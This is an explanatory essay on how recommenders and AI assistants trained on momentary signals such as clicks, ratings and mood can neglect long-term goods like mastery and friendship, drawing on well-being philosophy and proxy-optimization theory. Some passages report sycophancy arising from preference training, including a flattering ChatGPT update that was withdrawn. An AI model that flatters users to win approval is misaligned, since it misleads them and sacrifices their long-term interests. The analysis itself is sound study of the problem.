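# Momentary Well-Being Metrics and Long-Term Life Goods in Recommender and Assistant Design

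## Momentary signals and the goods that take years

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products a person sees. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, draft text and hold conversations. Companies tune both on momentary signals, which are data about a person's behaviour, approval or mood at or near the time of use, such as a click, a rating at the end of a chat, or perhaps a mood report the same afternoon. But much of what people want from life consists of long-term goods, such as mastery of a skill, a finished project or a lasting friendship, which take months or years to come about. Systems built to score well on momentary signals may serve these goods badly.

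Suppose a woman has just started learning Portuguese and wants to speak it fluently in three years. Every evening she spends twenty minutes on a video feed that mixes lessons with Brazilian comedy, then twenty more practising with an AI assistant. The company behind the feed logs which videos appeared, how many seconds of each she watched, what she liked or skipped, and when she next opened the app. The company behind the assistant has the text of her conversations, her thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a record of her return visits.

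Those logs do not measure her Portuguese. They do not show whether she can follow several people talking over one another, or how she would write an email without the assistant. The chat transcripts do contain signs of progress, since a reader could count her mistakes in March and again in September. But those signs do not affect training until someone turns them into a number and adds it to the objective.

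### What the companies collect

Engagement is how much people use a system, counted in clicks, minutes, messages or return visits. It is easy to gather because the software records it automatically, and it covers every user. The social network X released the code of its main feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The description X (2026) published with the code lists fifteen actions that a model predicts for each post, including a like, a reply, a click on the author's profile and time spent looking. Four of these express displeasure: pressing "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting.

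Ratings record users' opinions, through the thumbs-up under an assistant's answer or the short surveys that platforms insert between videos. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one such survey, which Meta added because likes and watch time gave an incomplete picture of what viewers wanted from its short-video feed. Randomly chosen viewers are asked "How well does this video match your interests?" and answer on a five-point scale, as PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports. Meta trains a model on the answers and uses it in ranking. Todd Beaupré of YouTube, quoted by Search Engine Journal, says that YouTube runs satisfaction surveys for a similar reason, to learn how viewers feel about the time they spend as well as what they do.

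Surveys correct some errors in engagement data. A person can watch a video to the end out of irritation, and a survey lets her say so. But Meta asks how well one video matches the viewer's interests, so the language learner could truthfully give the comedy sketch five out of five every night for three years.

In experience sampling, participants carry a small computer that prompts them at random moments during the day to report what they are doing and how they feel (Kahneman and Riis, *Living, and thinking about it*). Because the interruptions are a burden, Kahneman and several colleagues devised a less demanding substitute, the day reconstruction method. Respondents divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings in each from 0 to 6. When 1,018 working women in Texas did this, their average enjoyment was 4.68 while socializing with friends, 2.97 while commuting alone and 2.15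 when the only activity was dealing with the boss.

Psychologists built these methods for research, but a developer could also use the answers as a training target, as a platform does with a survey. The developer would ask a sample of users, train a model to predict what everyone else would have answered, and reward the system for whatever raises the prediction. The learner might well report a worse mood after an hour of verb drills than after an hour of comedy.

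### How a recommender ranks

The large platforms keep their full systems secret, but *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) pieces together the common design from company posts, academic papers, journalism and leaked documents. Automated filters first remove everything on the platform that breaks its rules. A fast, rough model then cuts the remaining items, which can number in the millions, to around 500 candidates. A slower, more accurate model scores each candidate for this user at this moment, and the software sorts the list by score. A last pass rearranges the top of the list, for instance so that one author does not fill the screen.

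The score is mostly a weighted sum of predicted behaviour:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

Each P is the probability that the user will take an action if the item appears, and each w is a weight for how much that action counts. Models trained on records of past engagement estimate the probabilities. Staff set the weights, or an algorithm searches for those that most improve an overall measure such as retention, the share of users who come back.

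Suppose the learner's feed uses three actions and has two candidates for the top slot. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic follows the formula.

| | Finishes the video | Shares it | Presses "not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 4 | −10 | |
| Lesson on the subjunctive | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Comedy sketch | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.72 |

The sketch ranks well above the lesson. The table has no column for any extra benefit the lesson would bring to her Portuguese, so that benefit cannot change the order. The record of her evening with the sketch then becomes training data. Meta's *Friend Bubbles* (2026) describes this kind of loop for a Reels feature that highlights videos friends have interacted with. Records of how people respond are fed back into the model, which learns to pick more of what they responded to.

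Thorburn and colleagues also point out that no real platform ranks on engagement alone. Scores include penalties for material such as low-quality news and advertising farms, and companies change the weights as their priorities change. A company that chooses its weights to improve retention also lengthens its horizon, which is how far into the future its objective counts consequences, from the next few seconds to days or weeks. The outcome it measures is still use of the product. X has moved away from manual corrections. It says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its system and uses a large neural network to estimate relevance from each user's engagement history.

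### How preference training turns comparisons into a reward

An assistant begins as a language model trained to predict the text in a very large collection. Developers then apply preference training, which makes the model more likely to give responses that people, or models used in their place, rate higher. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In its textbook version, a person reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Many thousands of such choices serve to train a second model, the preference model, which gives any response a numerical score r. Developers fit the scores so that they reproduce the choices, usually with this formula:

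P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When responses A and B have equal scores, there is an even chance that a rater prefers A. That chance rises to about 73% if A leads by one point and about 88% if it leads by two. The assistant then writes responses, the preference model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. Once the score is used as the reward, it becomes a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimizes in place of what matters.

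If a learner types a clumsy sentence in Portuguese, an assistant might polish it and add a compliment (response A), or point to the verb and ask her to try again (response B). A rater who prefers A has recorded a real preference, and A may even be the better reply for someone tired and close to giving up. But the rater chose within a minute or so, and only a later test could show which reply leaves the learner speaking better Portuguese next spring.

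Sharma, McCain and two colleagues (2026) describe the same limitation in *Who's in Charge?*; Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The paper says that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences, so training on them may fail to serve users' long-term interests. It can also encourage sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery beyond what the facts or the user's interests support. Developers now add other material, including synthetic examples generated from written principles, though human feedback remains central. Users' ratings may not fix this problem. In feedback data from Claude, Sharma and colleagues found above-average thumbs-up rates for conversations that a classifier had flagged as liable to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They acknowledge that this may reflect a lasting human wish to defer, but thumbs-up rates cannot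 distinguish a lasting wish from a passing one.

### Happiness by the moment and happiness in memory

There is a respectable defence of momentary data, which is that a life consists of moments and of nothing else. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won a Nobel prize in economics, gave this idea its most careful modern form. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, started from how good or bad a person's experience is at each instant. The value of an episode is the sum of those instants over time (strictly, the integral), and a person's objective happiness over a period is the average:

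H = (1/T) × ∫ u(t) dt

Here u(t) is the quality of experience at time t, and T is the length of the period. The sum and the average always rank two periods of equal length the same way. Experience sampling estimates H, since random prompts give a representative sample of moments.

The measure depends on several assumptions, which Kahneman and Riis set out. People must be able to report whether a moment is good or bad, and to rank how good or bad it is. Reports must be comparable between people. For a given set of feelings, the order of good and bad moments must not affect the total, and every moment must carry equal weight. The last assumption looks wrong for milestones, and Kahneman and Riis answer with the example of a college graduation. The ceremony is one moment in the sum, but graduation raises the quality of a great many others, because graduates look forward to it for years and remember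 it long after, and because it changes what they do next.

The learner's first unscripted conversation in Recife would count in the same way. A moment-based theory therefore does not support a feed that trades her fluency for comedy, because the theory sums the moments of her whole life, including every later conversation, and not only tonight's. This reply works for delayed benefits, whose value lies wholly in later moments, but it may not work for whole-life goods, whose value belongs to a life or a long stretch of one and, on some theories, cannot be captured by any sum of moments.

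Kahneman distinguished the self that lives through each moment from the self that remembers and evaluates it later. In one trial of an experiment, participants held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. Kahneman explained this choice by the peak-end rule, by which people judge a past episode largely by its most intense moment and its last one. The episode's length has very little effect on their judgment, a finding called duration neglect.

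Later research supports both, with a qualification. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and people's overall verdicts. The plain average of the whole experience did about as well, so memory is more reliable than the cold-water trial suggests. Duration had almost no effect. If that carries over to apps, an end-of-session rating barely reflects whether the session took ten minutes or two hours. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, tested the pattern in daily life, using 131,575 reports from 1,889 people. Peaks and endings again had outsized influence, but its size depended on the wording of the final question, which a survey designer can change.

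Kahneman and Riis cite a study of holidays in which remembered enjoyment predicted whether people wanted to repeat the trip, but enjoyment recorded during it did not. Return visits to an app could likewise depend more on how people remember their last session than on how they felt during it. In that case, engagement and mood reports would measure different things.

Overall life satisfaction, a person's judgment of their life as a whole, is even further removed from momentary feelings. In the Texas study, its correlation with the feelings reported for a single day was only 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. Sampling only one day would weaken the correlation in any case, but the two measures were also related to different things. Income had a correlation of 0.20 with life satisfaction and 0.05 with daily enjoyment. Divorced women were slightly less satisfied with their lives than married women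 but reported slightly better moods.

Kahneman at first treated such verdicts as flawed reports of happiness. By 2005, when his chapter with Riis appeared, he had dropped that view and thought researchers should measure both, partly because people care deeply about the story of their lives. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him why people do not spend more time with friends, given how much they enjoy it. Kahneman answered that people do not try to maximize happiness in that sense: "They actually want to maximize their satisfaction with themselves and with their lives." That conclusion was one of his reasons for leaving the field. He also told the newspaper Haaretz, in an interview that the blog Conversable Economist quotes, that people "don't want to be happy the way I've defined the term".

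This claim about what people want does not settle what is good for them. Kahneman's own cold-water participants wanted the more painful trial. Life satisfaction also does not measure any particular long-term good, since the learner could be content with her life and still unable to order lunch in Portuguese. The change of mind has a narrower consequence for the design of recommenders and assistants, which is that a company cannot defend a mood-based or click-based target merely by saying that it gives people what they want, because they may want things that neither moods nor clicks record.

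People also choose to give up long-term goods, often for good reasons. The learner might drop Portuguese in the second year to look after a parent, or decide that she likes the comedy and is content not to learn the subjunctive. A feed that went along with either decision would not have wronged her. So the loss of a long-term good does not by itself show that a system is at fault. The question is whether tuning a system on momentary signals makes users lose long-term goods that they would not give up themselves. In the learner's case, it does if her Portuguese is worse because the ranking put the sketch first on nights when she would have put the lesson first, had she known what three years of each kind of evening would bring.

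## Identifying the kind of long-term good at stake

Anyone who wants a system to serve a long-term good should first work out what kind of good it is. Fluent Portuguese may be valuable only because of the conversations, jokes and trips that follow from it. It is then a delayed benefit, which a developer can in principle capture by measuring well-being over a period long enough to include those later moments. But fluency may also matter because the learner has succeeded at something they worked on for three years, whatever the practice and the later conversations are like. It would then be a whole-life good, and even a perfect record of the learner's well-being at every moment until death could leave out part of its value.

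Philosophers of well-being, who study how well a life goes for the person living it, disagree about whether whole-life goods exist. Much of their dispute depends on a comparison of two imaginary lives.

### Two lives with the same total

*Well-Being and Time* (Velleman, 1991) describes two lives and stipulates that they contain the same total of momentary well-being. One starts with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, then improves through years of struggle to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then declines through a midlife full of disasters to a miserable old age. *The Significance of a Life's Shape* (Dorsey, 2015) quotes the philosopher Larry Temkin's numerical version of a similar pair, in which each life has five segments of twenty years.

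| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising life | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 250 |
| Falling life | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 250 |

If the value of a life is the sum of its moments, these two lives are equally good, and raising the last segment of the falling life from 10 to 12 would make it the better one. Many people find that hard to accept because they think the rising life is clearly better.

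Dorsey sets out Velleman's argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. If well-being is additive, then adding up how well off a person is at each moment of a period gives the value of the whole period.
2. Relations between events, especially the parts they play in a person's life story, can affect how good the period is.
3. Those relations cannot affect how well off the person is at any single moment.
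4. So adding up the moments does not give the value of the period, and well-being is not additive.

Velleman supports the second step with several cases. In one, a politician spends years out of power and then either wins high office or wins the lottery and retires. Both endings could make him equally well off from day to day, but only the election makes his years of effort worthwhile. In another, ten unhappy years of marriage are followed either by divorce and a happy second marriage or by happiness with the same partner. The good and bad days are the same in both versions, but the bad years are wasted if the couple divorces and become the foundation of the later happiness if they stay together.

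The third step relies on Velleman's view that how well off someone is at a moment depends on the facts of that moment. Success at fifty may compensate for a miserable childhood, but it does not make the childhood any less miserable.

Velleman denies that any sum of well-being over time can capture the value of a life, even a sum that gives later years more weight. The election and the lottery win could produce the same numbers in the same order and still make for lives of different value. His argument requires only that preferring the rising life be reasonable, not that everyone prefer it, because the additive view rules out any possibility that the preference is correct.

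### Replies to the argument

People who prefer the rising life may not have fully accepted that the totals are equal. They may be unconsciously assuming that adults feel success and failure more intensely than children do. Velleman replies that people do not give this reason when asked, and would more likely say that a life that improves is better than one that gets worse. He adds that if well-being were additive, a happy childhood would be a gain that no later disaster could take away, but people who read about a happy childhood in a biography do not conclude that the subject has already secured fifteen years of good life.

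This reply is not decisive, because people often cannot identify the assumptions behind their judgments. The marriage case is more convincing than the rising and falling lives, since the good and bad years come at the same ages in both versions. Still, Raibley reports in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being* that defenders of the additive view suspect readers of such cases may be confusing a life that makes a better story with a life that is better for the person living it.

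Richard Kraut would explain the cases through experience, since he argues in *Oysters and Experience Machines* (2017) that well-being consists entirely of good experiences. These include pleasure, but also a sense of accomplishment and feelings of loving and being loved. Memory and expectation also affect present experience, as when a listener hears each bar of music in light of the bars before it. A success after years of struggle may therefore feel richer than a lottery win, and painful years may deepen a person's experience of life when that person can fit them into a larger whole. On this view, a life story matters only so far as someone experiences it. If the rising life is better, it must contain better experiences, so the two totals were never equal.

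Jeff McMahan, reviewing Kraut's later book *The Quality of Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that Kraut assesses a lifetime by adding up the well-being of its parts and denies that improvement over time adds anything by itself. McMahan's main objection concerns illusions. Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that gives people any experiences they choose while they float in a tank. McMahan accepts that chess or tennis might be as good in the machine, but not that the illusion of being loved by people who do not exist could be as good as real love. He concedes that he has no argument that would convince those who disagree.

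Dale Dorsey accepts that the shape of a life is significant and asks why. He considers five explanations:

- A decline tends to cause further harm, such as regret.
- People want their lives to improve.
- Good things are worth more when they come later.
- Improvement is good in itself.
- A rising line is often a sign of some other good, such as success in a long-term project.

Dorsey thinks the first two explanations do not go far enough, because someone might feel no regret about his decline and have no wishes about the shape of his life, yet the decline would still seem to matter. Dorsey argues against the next two by comparing a weekend that starts with a wonderful Friday evening and continues with a hangover to one that starts with the hangover and ends with the wonderful evening on Sunday. The second weekend would be better if improvement were good in itself or later pleasures were worth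 more, but Dorsey sees no real difference between them.

He also compares John Riggins, an American football player who peaked at thirty-three, with Jack McKeon, who won baseball's World Series as a manager in his seventies. The later peak is no reason to prefer McKeon's life, because both men succeeded in what they had worked for. So Dorsey favours the last explanation, on which the achievement matters and an upward trajectory is an imperfect sign of it.

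This allows Dorsey to reject the third step of Velleman's argument. Suppose a man wanders into a ceremony and wins the Heisman Trophy, the award for the best player in college football. The moment is good for him, but it would be better for a player who had trained for years. If earlier and later events can affect how good a moment is, then the sum of the moments can include the value of the achievement. Dorsey's method of adding would rank lives exactly as Velleman's theory does, and he thinks it matters little which one we choose.

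On Dorsey's account, O. J. Simpson's Heisman win was worth less to him at the time because of the disgrace that came decades later. Nobody at the ceremony, including Simpson, could have known that. Anyone who scored his life moment by moment would have to go back and change the scores. A record of how moments felt at the time would therefore miss something on Dorsey's theory as well as on Velleman's, even though Dorsey can still treat the value of a life as the sum of the values of its moments.

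### Whether value sits in moments

Raibley uses the name atomism for the view that the value of a life comes from its moments. In its full form it combines three claims:

- Well-being at a moment is more basic than well-being over a period, and explains it.
- How well off a person is at a moment depends only on what is true at that moment.
- The order of the moments makes no difference to the value of the whole.

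Kahneman's objective happiness fits all three. Raibley's main examples are the philosophers Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley, both hedonists, who think only pleasure is good for people in itself. Feldman builds the value of a life out of tiny facts, such as Jones being happy to degree +12 at noon on a certain day. The value of such a fact doesn't depend on what else happens in Jones's life.

Other philosophers reject different combinations of the three claims. Velleman keeps the second and rejects the other two. Raibley's doubt about this position is that it leaves somewhat mysterious why a person's well-being at a time and over a life should be so disconnected. Dorsey rejects the second claim but agrees with the atomists about order. Antti Kauppinen thinks that a moment gets its value from its contribution to the whole life, and that a life is better when its later activities build on earlier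 ones. Pleasure fits atomism most easily because it happens at a definite time. A desire for something in the future is harder to fit because the desire and its object occur at different times.

In *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, Ben Bramble goes to the opposite extreme from the atomists. He argues that there is no such thing as being well off at a moment or during a period, and that only whole lives go well or badly. He imagines a parent looking at a newborn and hoping that things will go as well as possible for the child. Bramble says the parent is hoping for a good life, and cares about the child's teenage years only for what they will contribute to it. He also describes a man near death who would be much more comfortable if he took a drug he has campaigned against for most of his life. If refusing the drug would make his life better as a whole, he has most reason to refuse it, however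 much comfort he gives up.

Bramble's example of a television comedy is closest to the learner's evenings. A viewer knows every line of a favourite sitcom and still giggles at it. Bramble doubts that she has any self-interested reason to watch it again if doing so adds nothing to the value of her life as a whole. One objection is that pain is bad for people while it lasts, whatever happens later. Bramble answers that pain is bad because anything that feels like that plainly makes a life worse.

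Rosati (2021), in *The Normative Significance of Temporal Well-Being*, replies that the crib case reports what some parents think and cannot establish what well-being is. She also asks how years of happy marriage could help to make a life good if they were not good in themselves. Her strongest examples are Harriet Tubman and Frederick Douglass, who escaped slavery and became leaders of the fight against it. On Bramble's view, their years of enslavement were bad only because of how they affected the value of their lives as a whole. Rosati does not find this credible. She thinks anyone who cared about Tubman and Douglass would still want to spare them those years, even if the years had somehow led to better lives overall.

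This seems right, and it gives momentary data a secure but limited role. A pleasant evening can be good for the learner even if it does not improve her Portuguese, so concern for long-term goods does not justify treating her enjoyment as worthless. Rosati suggests that philosophers should worry less about how long a period is and more about what fills it. Close relationships and work that people love make both a year and a life go well. Many of these goods take time, and some have no substitute. Two people who have known each other since they were young share a history that neither could have with a new friend, however good the new friend's company.

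### Three goods on three theories

To decide what to measure, a designer also needs a view of what makes a life go well. Hedonists say it is the balance of pleasure over pain. Another answer is life satisfaction, which psychologists often call happiness. Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or approve of them. *Well-Being*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of the psychologist Martin Seligman's list of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Philosophers usually add desire theories, according to which a life goes well when people get what they want.

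For a hedonist, fluency in Portuguese is purely a delayed benefit, worth the pleasure of practising and later using the language minus the boredom of the drills. On a life satisfaction theory, fluency counts if it leads the learner to judge her life more favourably. She could reach the same judgment by lowering her ambitions, and the theory then implies that she has lost nothing. An objective list theorist can say that fluency is good for her in itself, so she is worse off without it even if she is content.

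The theories differ more clearly in the case of a finished project. Suppose a man spends ten years writing a history of his town and dies happy, unaware that a fire has just destroyed the only copy. The fire changes neither his pleasure nor his satisfaction, so on the first two theories it does him no harm. If accomplishment is on the list, the fire may well harm him. The value of his project also looks like a whole-life good, because losing the book changes what his ten years of work achieved.

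Theories of well-being differ on whether one twenty-year friendship is better than twenty one-year friendships. If the hours are equally enjoyable, a hedonist must call the two equally good. A person might or might not be more satisfied with the long friendship. An objective list theorist can give weight to the shared history, and can also deny that someone who secretly despises you is a friend, even if you enjoy their company.

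The table applies this to someone who designs or evaluates a recommender or an AI assistant.

| Theory | What to measure for mastery | For a finished project | For a lasting friendship | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Feelings during practice and during use of the skill in later years | Feelings during the work and after it ends | Feelings in the friend's company, and loneliness without it, over years | Delayed benefit |
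| Life satisfaction | Whether users who gain the skill later rate their lives higher | Whether users who finish later rate their lives higher | Whether users who keep their friends later rate their lives higher | Delayed benefit if only the later ratings count, though each rating may look back over many years |
| Objective lists | What the user can do without the AI's help | Whether the work is complete, meets the user's aims and is the user's own | Whether both people stay in touch, confide in each other and help each other | Whole-life good if the history adds value of its own; otherwise a good that lasts for years |

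A hedonist needs the kind of data that experience sampling already provides, but collected over a much longer period. An objective list theorist needs information that mood reports don't contain, such as a test score, whether a manuscript was finished, or a friend's account of events. If the good is also a whole-life good, the designer has to consider that stretch of life as a whole, for example by asking whether the finished work grew out of the earlier effort or merely came after it. Such questions require judgment, and a longer series of mood scores would not answer them.

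### Why a hedonist can share the worry

Simple hedonism might seem to favour the comedy feed, because if mild pleasures add up, enough of them outweigh anything. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart argued that a creature like an oyster, with hardly any consciousness and only the faintest surplus of pleasure, would have a better life than any human being if it lived long enough. Kraut agrees that only experience counts but rejects this conclusion. He thinks the best human experiences belong to a higher order of value, so that enough of them are better than any quantity of an oyster's pleasures. In his analogy, a student who writes many C papers is still a worse student than one who writes a few A papers.

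But a designer can worry about the learner without settling that dispute, because even within an ordinary lifetime, the learner's choices affect how pleasant her later years will be. Twenty minutes a night for three years comes to 365 hours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each hour of comedy is 1.5 points more enjoyable than an hour of lessons. She then loses about 548 points by choosing the lessons. Suppose also that fluency later gives her two hours of conversation a week, each one point more enjoyable than an hour of what she would otherwise be doing. She gains 104 points a year and makes up the loss a little more than five years after she finishes learning. Comedy would therefore score higher in an evaluation that stopped after the third year, but the lessons would score higher if it ran for another ten.

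The same reasoning applies to friendship. The women in the Texas study enjoyed few things as much as time with friends, so someone who lets her friendships lapse in her thirties may lose thousands of enjoyable hours by seventy. A strict hedonist therefore has reason to object to a system that weakens skills and friendships, even without believing in whole-life goods. The hedonist's disagreement with Velleman or an objective list theorist makes a practical difference only when the later pleasures would not make up for the enjoyment given up now. For example, if the learner would rarely have spoken Portuguese, a hedonist would tell her to watch the comedy.

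## Working out when a training signal will sacrifice a long-term good

Tuning a system on quick signals does not by itself harm slow goods. A feed ranked on watch time alone would serve the language learner perfectly well if lessons were what she watched longest. Neglect becomes likely when four conditions hold together:

- The signal omits the good, so a change in her Portuguese does not change the score.
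- The good competes with the signal, because whatever raises the score uses time or effort that she would otherwise put into Portuguese.
- Optimization is strong enough to push that trade a long way.
- Nothing later corrects it, such as a new objective from the company or a decision by the learner to change her habits or leave.

### What happens to a good that the signal omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved what follows from an idealized version of these conditions. Their model describes the world by L attributes, such as enjoyment or skill, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Limited resources mean she can't have as much as she likes of everything. The designer gives the system a proxy that includes only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The system then changes the world gradually, within the resource limit, until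 the proxy is as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at the lowest value it can take. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would improve its score, so the system would not have finished.

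The learner splits an hour of her evening between comedy and practice. The feed measures the comedy through watch time but does not measure the practice. Suppose each activity is worth the square root of the minutes she spends on it, so the first few minutes are worth the most.

| Minutes of comedy | Minutes of practice | Value of comedy (measured) | Value of practice (unmeasured) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
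| 10 | 50 | 3.2 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 30 | 30 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| 50 | 10 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| 60 | 0 | 7.7 | 0 | 7.7 |

If she starts with 10 minutes of comedy, a system that maximizes the measured column makes her evening better at first, because she was having too little fun. Beyond 30 minutes, each extra minute of comedy leaves her worse off overall. The measured value still rises, so the system keeps adding comedy until she has no practice time left.

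Driving an omitted good to its minimum can be the right choice. If a minute of comedy were always worth more to her than a minute of practice, she should spend the whole hour on comedy. The second theorem identifies when the outcome must be bad. It applies when, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at or above that level is closed and bounded. Strong enough optimization of any incomplete proxy then takes utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, the condition means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns tend to produce this situation, and a result this general also requires the condition.

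How much a person can lose depends on how far the attribute can fall. Practice time cannot drop below zero, so the learner in the table loses at most about 3.3 points compared with the best split. A beginner who never learns Portuguese is no worse at it than when she started. A person can lose more when the attribute is something she already has, such as a marriage or the skill she earns her living by.

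Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total utility of 20. Optimizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, for a total utility of about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. Optimization eventually leaves the designer worse off than at the start, whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

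### When goods compete, and how far the system pushes

In this model, goods always compete because more of any attribute uses up more of the shared resource. Real goods sometimes help each other. A Brazilian sketch is listening practice, and the learner may enjoy the lessons more as she improves, so watch time and fluency could rise together. An assistant's clear explanation of the subjunctive may both earn a thumbs-up and teach her something. To judge whether goods compete, an evaluator needs to know what the user would otherwise have done. An evening feed doesn't reduce a person's Portuguese practice if she would have spent the time watching television. With an assistant, the goods may compete for effort more than time, since a person who lets it write her emails skips the work that would have taught her. Experiments can test whether that happens by measuring unaided performance, which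 is how well people do once the help is gone.

The same signal can help under weak optimization and harm under strong optimization, as the table shows between 10 and 60 minutes of comedy. An early test that improves both the score and the user's welfare is therefore weak evidence about a later version of the system. OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025, when it released a ChatGPT update so flattering that it withdrew it within days. User approval was a useful training signal, but *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company's teams concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

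Correction can prevent the bad outcome even if the proxy stays incomplete, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two forms of it. One is to forbid the system from changing the attributes the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. For the learner, this could mean that the feed may show any comedy but may not reduce her minutes of practice. But a designer would have to protect a long list of attributes, many of them unknown.

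The other form is to replace the proxy at regular intervals with one built on whatever matters most at that point. This guarantees improvement if the system makes only small changes between updates and never lowers an omitted attribute without using the resources this frees. If the system might waste resources in this way, the safest policy in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

This second repair works only if someone can see the omitted attributes, because in the model, the human can inspect the whole state of the world before choosing the next proxy. A company that has never tested anyone's Portuguese cannot notice that it is getting worse. The system must also change slowly enough for people to react. That is hard to arrange when a good takes three years to appear and a company may revise its ranking many times a year.

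### How much weight a distant benefit gets

Suppose the company does measure fluency and adds it to the objective. The horizon can still remove most of its influence. Objectives that look ahead commonly use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to how far away it is:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is today's reward, r₁ is tomorrow's, and G is the total that training tries to raise. A benefit that arrives after t days has weight γᵗ. Over three years, or 1,095 days, small differences in γ compound. 1/(1 − γ), often called the effective horizon, is roughly how far ahead the objective reaches.

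| Discount factor per day | Effective horizon | Weight of a benefit 1,095 days away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 days | 0.000017 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 days | 0.33 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 days | 0.90 |

At a daily discount factor of 0.99, a benefit in three years would have to be about 60,000 times as large as one today to count equally. A factor of 0.999 discounts the future much less but can still give the wrong answer. In the earlier invented example, three years of lessons reduced the learner's enjoyment by about 548 points, and fluency then added 1,040 over the next ten years. At 0.999, the discounted loss is about 333 points and the discounted gain only 93, so the system would choose comedy. At 0.9999, the loss is 519 and the gain 781, so it would choose the lessons.

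A system scored on single turns gives no weight to what actually happens later. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual situation in preference training. A rater may still prefer a reply because it seems likely to help in the long run, but training then rewards the rater's guess without checking whether it was right.

A longer horizon makes it harder to work out which of many earlier actions caused a later result, a problem researchers call credit assignment. A click arrives within seconds and can be tied to one video. But if the learner watches 30 videos a night for three years, the feed makes 32,850 choices before she takes one fluency test. Her score also depends on her job, her friends and whether she went to Brazil, and it doesn't show which videos helped. An algorithm could look for patterns across millions of users, but each video's effect would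 be tiny compared with the other differences between users, and the feed would have changed before the results came in.

The problem already appears over much shorter periods. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes users' return visits as a sparse, delayed signal with an uncertain relation to their reactions to each item. The method treats a return as feedback on the whole session and divides the credit among its items. This makes retention usable for training, but the algorithm still has to infer each item's share. Anderson and colleagues expect that, as the horizon grows, training will drift towards whatever signal is dense and available. As partial remedies, developers can reward intermediate signs of progress, which is a form of reward shaping, or train on a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that predicts the later one.

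### Why longer sessions can mean opposite things

The analysis so far has treated the user's behaviour as a fair record of what she wants, at least for the evening. But people sometimes act against their own wishes, as when they eat crisps that they wish the host would take away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this conflict in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They assume that the platform wants only to make users happy but can observe only how long they stay, so any harm in the model comes from misreading users.

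Each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which decides whether to open the app and whose judgment counts as the user's real interest. Four quantities describe a session:

- p is the probability that an item makes the impulsive self carry straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still has something to gain from another.
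- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while that interest lasts.
- W is the outside option, meaning what she would gain by spending the same time elsewhere.

A session has two phases. While the reflective self is still interested, the user gains v̄ − W per item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then she has had enough, but the impulsive self may keep her scrolling for another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs her W, since she gets nothing from the item and gives up whatever else she could be doing. Adding the phases gives:

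Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second expression is negative, the reflective self does not open the app, so both length and utility are zero. The table sets W at 1 and uses invented values for the rest.

| Content | p | q | v̄ | Session length (items) | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
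| Holds her interest for longer | 0.5 | 0.875 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Padded out | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.5 | 9 | 3 |

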